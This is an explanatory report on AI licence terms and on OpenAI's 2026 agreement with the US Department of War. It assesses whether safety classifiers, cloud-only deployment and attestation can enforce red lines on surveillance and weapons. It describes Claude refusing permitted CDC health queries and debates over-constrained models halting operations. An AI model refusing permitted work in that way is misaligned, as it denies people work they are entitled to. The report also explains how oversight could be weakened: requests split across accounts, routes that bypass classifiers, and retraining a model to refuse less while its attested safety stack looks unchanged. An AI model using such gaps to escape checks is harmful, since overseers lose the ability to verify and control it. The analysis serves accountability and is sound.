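A signed statement can cover facts that a hash can't verify, such as whether a company has trained a model on its customer's data, but its reliability depends on what the signer knows. Baker Botts, another law firm, illustrated this problem in the March draft with the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision of the clause, although its only relationship with that provider was a click-through agreement that it couldn't negotiate.

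The final clause requires somewhat less. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it remains responsible for implementing the clause. The small company would still have to rely largely on what its provider told it.

Both kinds of evidence are called "attestation", so a buyer who reads "attestation received" in a compliance file may wrongly assume that somebody checked the software. A licence that uses both should give them different names, such as "hardware report" and "signed statement", and specify which one each clause requires.

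### Who decides what a vague term means

The parties to the licence will rarely argue about whether two hashes match. If they disagree about a miss rate, an independent expert can rerun the test. Disputes about conduct are harder, because if the parties can't agree on what "fraudulent" means, a court or an arbitrator will have to decide.

The GSA clause shows how open to interpretation such words can be. It lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that an administration with a political agenda could broadly interpret the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, though he considered the final wording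 much less open to abuse than the earlier drafts.

Under GSA's general rule, undefined words keep their common dictionary meaning (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*), but a dictionary won't settle whether a paragraph about climate policy is ideological.

In a US federal contract, the contracting officer interprets the term first. A contractor who disagrees can take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Kanzawa's *Contract Disputes Recap* covers recent rulings from these bodies on terminations for default and on whether a contract had incorporated the contractor's proposed terms by reference. A vendor that wants its usage limits to apply should therefore make sure that the signed contract includes them.

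An appeal takes time, and until it ends, the party that can switch the system off has a large advantage. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. In the licensing example, the developer has this advantage because it controls the keys. If it decides that debt-collection letters are fraudulent, it can stop the operator's service long before an arbitrator rules otherwise. Clause 6 therefore requires reasonable grounds. An operator with any bargaining power should also ask for a quick hearing and compensation if the developer proves wrong.

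Examples attached to the contract can settle many of these arguments in advance. The people who labelled the classifier's test set already decided the borderline cases, and the parties can attach those decisions as a guide to what clause 3 means. They should not attach the classifier's policy rule as the definition of fraud. That rule is narrower than the term, so the operator could run an investment scam without breaking its promise.

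### When a breach comes to light late

Suppose the bank traces the 2,000 letters to the operator eight months after the employee sent them. If keys last only a day, the developer can stop the model within a day by withholding the next key. This prevents more letters but doesn't help the people who answered the earlier ones.

The developer can also terminate the licence. Crowell & Moring note that the June draft of the GSA clause required written notice and a chance to cure the breach before termination for cause. A cure period makes sense for a breach of the configuration clause, since the operator can reload the right file. It makes less sense for fraud, because the letters have already been sent, so the licence should allow immediate termination for serious breaches of the conduct clause.

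Compensation is complicated because the developer may have lost very little, and the people who lost their savings have no contract with anyone involved. A licence can deal with the first problem by fixing a sum in advance, though courts in many countries won't enforce one that they regard as a punishment. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, can make the operator pay if victims sue the developer. A contract can also cap what a party owes. After a termination for cause, for example, GSA limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. On a \$2 million order, the contractor would pay at most \$500,000, even if removing the system cost \$900,000.

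A government can also debar a contractor, or exclude it from future contracts. Under the rules in Koses's memo, performance problems that persist or affect several contracts may justify considering debarment. The contractor normally has 30 days to respond. If the parties dispute important facts, an official decides what is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard) and may give weight to hearsay.

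American courts generally use the same standard for breach of contract, and it requires much less certainty than a hash provides. A log seldom proves intent, but a judge is unlikely to need more evidence than a log showing 2,000 nearly identical letters, the bank's confirmation that it never ordered them, and replies that led to an account in the employee's name.

All of this depends on the evidence still existing. Evidence can come from an audit right, the hourly log hashes that the developer already holds, complaints from victims, and documents that a court orders the operator to produce. If the software in the TEE deletes its log after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in the eighth month will find nothing about the letters, and the developer will have no log entries to check against its hashes. The licence could require the operator to keep an encrypted copy for as long as claims can last,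 while a third party holds the decryption key and releases it only in a dispute. The copy would also preserve three years of conversations from people who did nothing wrong, so the operator would have to tell its users about it.

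## Judging a public claim: OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War

A court can order an operator to hand over its logs in a dispute over fraudulent letters, but when the customer is a military and the conversations are classified, the public has to judge from what the company and the government release. The best-known case is OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 to supply models for the classified networks of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

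OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, sets out three "red lines": no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI wrote that its deployment architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers.

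### OpenAI's case for its safeguards

OpenAI argues that other AI companies reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It considers several layers of protection safer. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls the "safety stack", and has full discretion over them. It won't supply models without safety training. Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. The contract puts the limits in writing, existing law adds more, and OpenAI can terminate the agreement if the Department breaks its terms.

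Court records support part of this comparison. Anthropic sued the Department in March after its own negotiations collapsed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the military had been using Claude models. Anthropic's usage policy for this work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the ban was "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see the prompts. A monitor in the government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. A company that runs its own classifiers on live traffic and sees what they flag has a much better chance of catching a violation.

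It is harder to establish that OpenAI is in that position. In early March, Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described the technical systems as ones OpenAI still planned to build. OpenAI's post doesn't explain what the classifiers look for, how often they miss it, whether they block requests or only flag them, or whether OpenAI's staff may read classified prompts.

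The contract might answer some of these questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on documents the news site obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't yet include those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison doesn't favour OpenAI much.

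Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff on the day of the deal. The court's summary of the memo includes no technical reason for the criticism, so it is only a competitor's opinion.

### Remote attestation and the word "independently"

The public record doesn't show any use of remote attestation in this deployment. OpenAI doesn't mention it, and neither do The Intercept's reports on the contracts. It could still be in a blacked-out section or an unpublished design.

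OpenAI may not need attestation for its own purposes, because a company that starts the software on machines it controls already knows what it started. Attestation would be useful to OpenAI if somebody else administers the classified cloud and could change what runs there. OpenAI doesn't say in its post who administers it.

"Independently" here means independently of the Department, so outsiders still rely on OpenAI to check its own safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She was discussing risk forecasts that the contracts require, but the objection applies equally to a company's report that nobody has crossed its red lines. With attestation, cleared staff from a congressional committee could at least confirm which classifier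 was running without relying on OpenAI's word.

### The announced red lines and the contract wording

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published are narrower than the red lines it announced:

| Red line as announced | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", consistent with a list of laws. Added on 2 March: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with purchased data |
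| No directing autonomous weapons systems | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities |

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the restrictions as OpenAI announced them. That may be true of parts that remain secret. In the published parts, other laws and policies determine how far each restriction reaches, and the contract allows everything else that is lawful.

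### Mass domestic surveillance

The February wording left a gap because "private information" need not include data that anybody can buy. Axios' *Scoop* notes that location, web browsing and financial data from brokers would have remained available. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that the government can legally buy such data, and that using AI to analyse huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance.

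OpenAI's first reply to this concern was poor. Its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Department, doing this. Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated the practice, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' data for years.

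The second reply was better because the 2 March additions explicitly cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to be especially clear on this point and admitted that it had rushed the announcement. The parties had not yet formally signed the change when Axios reported it.

The additions also include the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies call it "incidental collection" when they gather Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and the government has long maintained that this is legal. The Department could therefore collect data on a great many Americans without, in its view, intending to surveil any of them.

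But some qualification of this kind is hard to avoid. An analyst who searches a foreign company's bank records will come across Americans, and an absolute ban would put the Department in breach by accident. A contract could use "knows or should know" instead, as in the sample licence's fraud clause. The Department would then be responsible for surveillance it should have foreseen, even if it had another aim.

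Suppose an analyst uploads 50,000 phone location records and asks which phones visited two particular addresses. A classifier can recognise this as location tracking and may recognise that both addresses are in Ohio. The records don't show which phones belong to "U.S. persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents, or whether a court approved the search. They also don't show whether the analyst is looking for a foreign spy or for everyone who attended a protest. In the categories used to sort Anthropic's policy, the red line depends on visible content, outside facts and intent.

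The word "mass" raises another problem, because a thousand analysts could each ask about one person. OpenAI runs the service, so it could notice the pattern by comparing accounts, but only if the Department lets it keep and search classified requests. The "System Oversight" section might grant or refuse that permission.

The classifier also needs a definition of what it should flag, but the agreement's published wording doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" to build dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) If he is right, OpenAI's classifier could flag every dossier correctly and the Department could still answer that none broke the contract.

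One of the March assurances would be easy to check. According to OpenAI, the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Software can block those agencies' accounts, although it can't stop another unit from passing them the results. But this assurance isn't in either clause OpenAI published in March, and Carson doubts it is in the contract at all, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work.

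### Autonomous weapons and the cloud

The weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires it, the published wording doesn't forbid the model from directing a weapon on its own. To apply the clause, a classifier would need information about which rules govern the operation and whether an officer will review the answer before anyone fires, and a request to locate the vehicles in an aerial photograph includes neither.

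The Department also writes its own policy, so it could weaken the clause without changing the contract. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, and that later changes won't loosen it. But in the published excerpts, only one document has an edition date, a Department directive of January 2023, and the sentence that cites it is about testing AI systems before deployment. The phrase about human control has no date. OpenAI's reading may rest on a part of the contract that it hasn't released.

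OpenAI relies more heavily on the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on the device, and the agreement doesn't allow that. This does rule out some uses, since a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio can't reach a model in a data centre. Keeping the weights in the cloud also lets OpenAI update a classifier or withdraw the service, which it can't do once a model is running on hardware the customer has taken into the field.

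But a weapon doesn't have to carry the model to use its decisions. A drone with a working data link could send pictures to the cloud and attack whatever the model selects. A delay of a few seconds would make it hard to steer the drone this way, but would barely affect the choice of a building to attack. The model could also draw up a target list for drones that fly hours later without any connection, or write the targeting program that the drones run. The deployment would be cloud-only in all of these cases.

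Language models already contribute to strikes without running on the weapon. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell also said in February that the Department didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If people do make these decisions, the red line isn't crossed, but showing that they do requires evidence about the review of each target, not about where the model runs. An approval gate could record each review, but as in the landlord's case, it would be unclear whether the reviewer did more than click.

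Cloud-only deployment does nothing to prevent surveillance, since data centres routinely analyse large databases. OpenAI seems to accept this. It lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about weapons, but not among those about surveillance.

### High-stakes decisions

OpenAI considers its third red line an advance over Anthropic, which had only the first two. The March additions didn't change the third line, and critics have paid it less attention than the others.

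Its wording has the same structure as the weapons clause. Suppose the Department uses a model to score employees for security clearances. If a regulation requires an official to approve each refusal, the model may not make that decision. If no rule requires approval, the published wording allows the Department to automate the refusals completely, even though the announced red line would forbid it.

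A classifier has a better chance of detecting "social credit" uses, because a request to give thousands of named people a loyalty score is recognisable from the text. However, it can't detect whether anybody loses a job because of the score.

### The engineers and the unpublished text

OpenAI offers its cleared staff as additional assurance against violations that software can't detect. An engineer who works beside the analysts may well learn why they want the phone records. But according to The Intercept, the contract describes the embedded engineers as helping government employees set up and use the system, and they may work in combatant commands. They are therefore support staff who could report a violation if they noticed one, but looking for violations isn't their job. OpenAI also promises safety researchers "in the loop" without defining their powers. The Department has more than two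 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so a small team would see only a fraction of the use.

Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clear up the doubts. He thought OpenAI and the Department might understand the same words differently. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but later told a critic that she didn't agree she was obliged to share contract language. There may be good reasons to keep parts of a military contract secret, but they are unlikely to apply to the definition of "surveillance", since OpenAI has already published the clause that uses the word.

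### Explicit prohibitions or all lawful uses

The Department had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

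An explicit prohibition still applies if the law changes or doesn't cover the prohibited use. In Anthropic's case, the prohibition was hard to enforce because the company couldn't see a breach. OpenAI says its agreement gives it more technical control, but its published promises are narrower than Anthropic's.

The Department's case begins with Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's position that no vendor should have a veto over military operations and that the law should set the limits. Elected officials, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to voters for how the military uses its tools. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Department, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

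That uncertainty could be dangerous in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. In the parallel case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, but the Department can test for that in advance.

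On 27 August 2026, the district court struck down the Department's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

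The Department's worry about shutdowns seems to apply more strongly to the arrangement OpenAI describes than to Anthropic's. OpenAI says it fully controls a live safety stack and can update it at any time. If its classifiers block requests, a bad update could stop an operation halfway through. If they only record requests, that risk disappears, but OpenAI would learn of a violation only afterwards. The published terms don't show whether the Department accepted blocking or insisted on recording only.

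### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on a version of the contract labelled P00003. This version lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver, and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

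OpenAI and the Department both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the Department had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Department spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

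The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The denials could be accurate, since drafts often contain demands that the other side rejects. But they concern a particular phrase, and a final contract could serve the same aim in different words.

A customer can have good reasons for wanting fewer refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has to ask about diseases to do its work, used the commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A contract that limits refusals of *permitted* requests only sets a maximum false-block rate, as the sample licence does.

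The definition in P00003, as reported, doesn't mention permitted requests. If 2% of requests cross a red line and the contract allows refusals of only 0.5% of all requests, even a perfect classifier must let three-quarters of the violations through. Under a contract for "all lawful purposes", the Department could regard almost any refusal as an error.

OpenAI could meet such a target without removing the safeguard. It could raise the threshold, narrow the policy rule, or switch the classifier from blocking to logging. It could also leave the classifier unchanged and train the main model to refuse less, which is the most natural reading of a clause about "models". The classifier would then have to catch everything the model used to refuse. An attestation of the classifier's weights, settings and policy text would be identical before and after this retraining, and OpenAI could truthfully say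 that its safety stack was still running.

Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean that the model probably has few safeguards or none. The phrase could also mean as few refusals as the red lines allow. A test that reports misses and false blocks separately would distinguish the two.

### What would settle it

Most of the evidence that would test OpenAI's claim probably exists already or would be cheap to produce:

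| Evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The "System Oversight" and "Mission Models" sections | OpenAI may inspect traffic, block requests and suspend service | The Department may overrule the classifiers, or refusals of all kinds have a ceiling |
| The classifiers' policy rules and actions | Each red line has its own rule, and OpenAI receives the alerts | No rule covers purchased data or targeting, or OpenAI can't read the alerts |
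| Tests of the deployed setup, with examples that OpenAI didn't write | Low miss rates for each red line, including jobs split over many requests | High miss rates, or only a single pooled score |
| Attestation or an inspection of the routing code | Every model, account and address passes through the classifiers | Some route avoids them |
| Records of legal approvals and human reviews | Flagged requests lead to a court order or a named reviewer | Nobody collects these records |
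| The history of alerts | OpenAI found violations and acted on them | A violation came to light that the classifiers had missed |

Little of this has to become public. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff could examine the classified parts and publish only their findings, much as an audit inside a TEE releases a result without the files. They could also interview the analysts, the most direct way to learn what the analysts intended.

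Without that kind of inquiry, OpenAI's claim is too strong as written. Classifiers could let the company verify that it screened the traffic and found nothing that matched its rules, but not that every surveillance request had a lawful purpose or that an officer really decided on every target. One confirmed violation that the classifiers missed would refute the claim, while a year without one would be weak evidence for it unless someone with access had been looking for violations.
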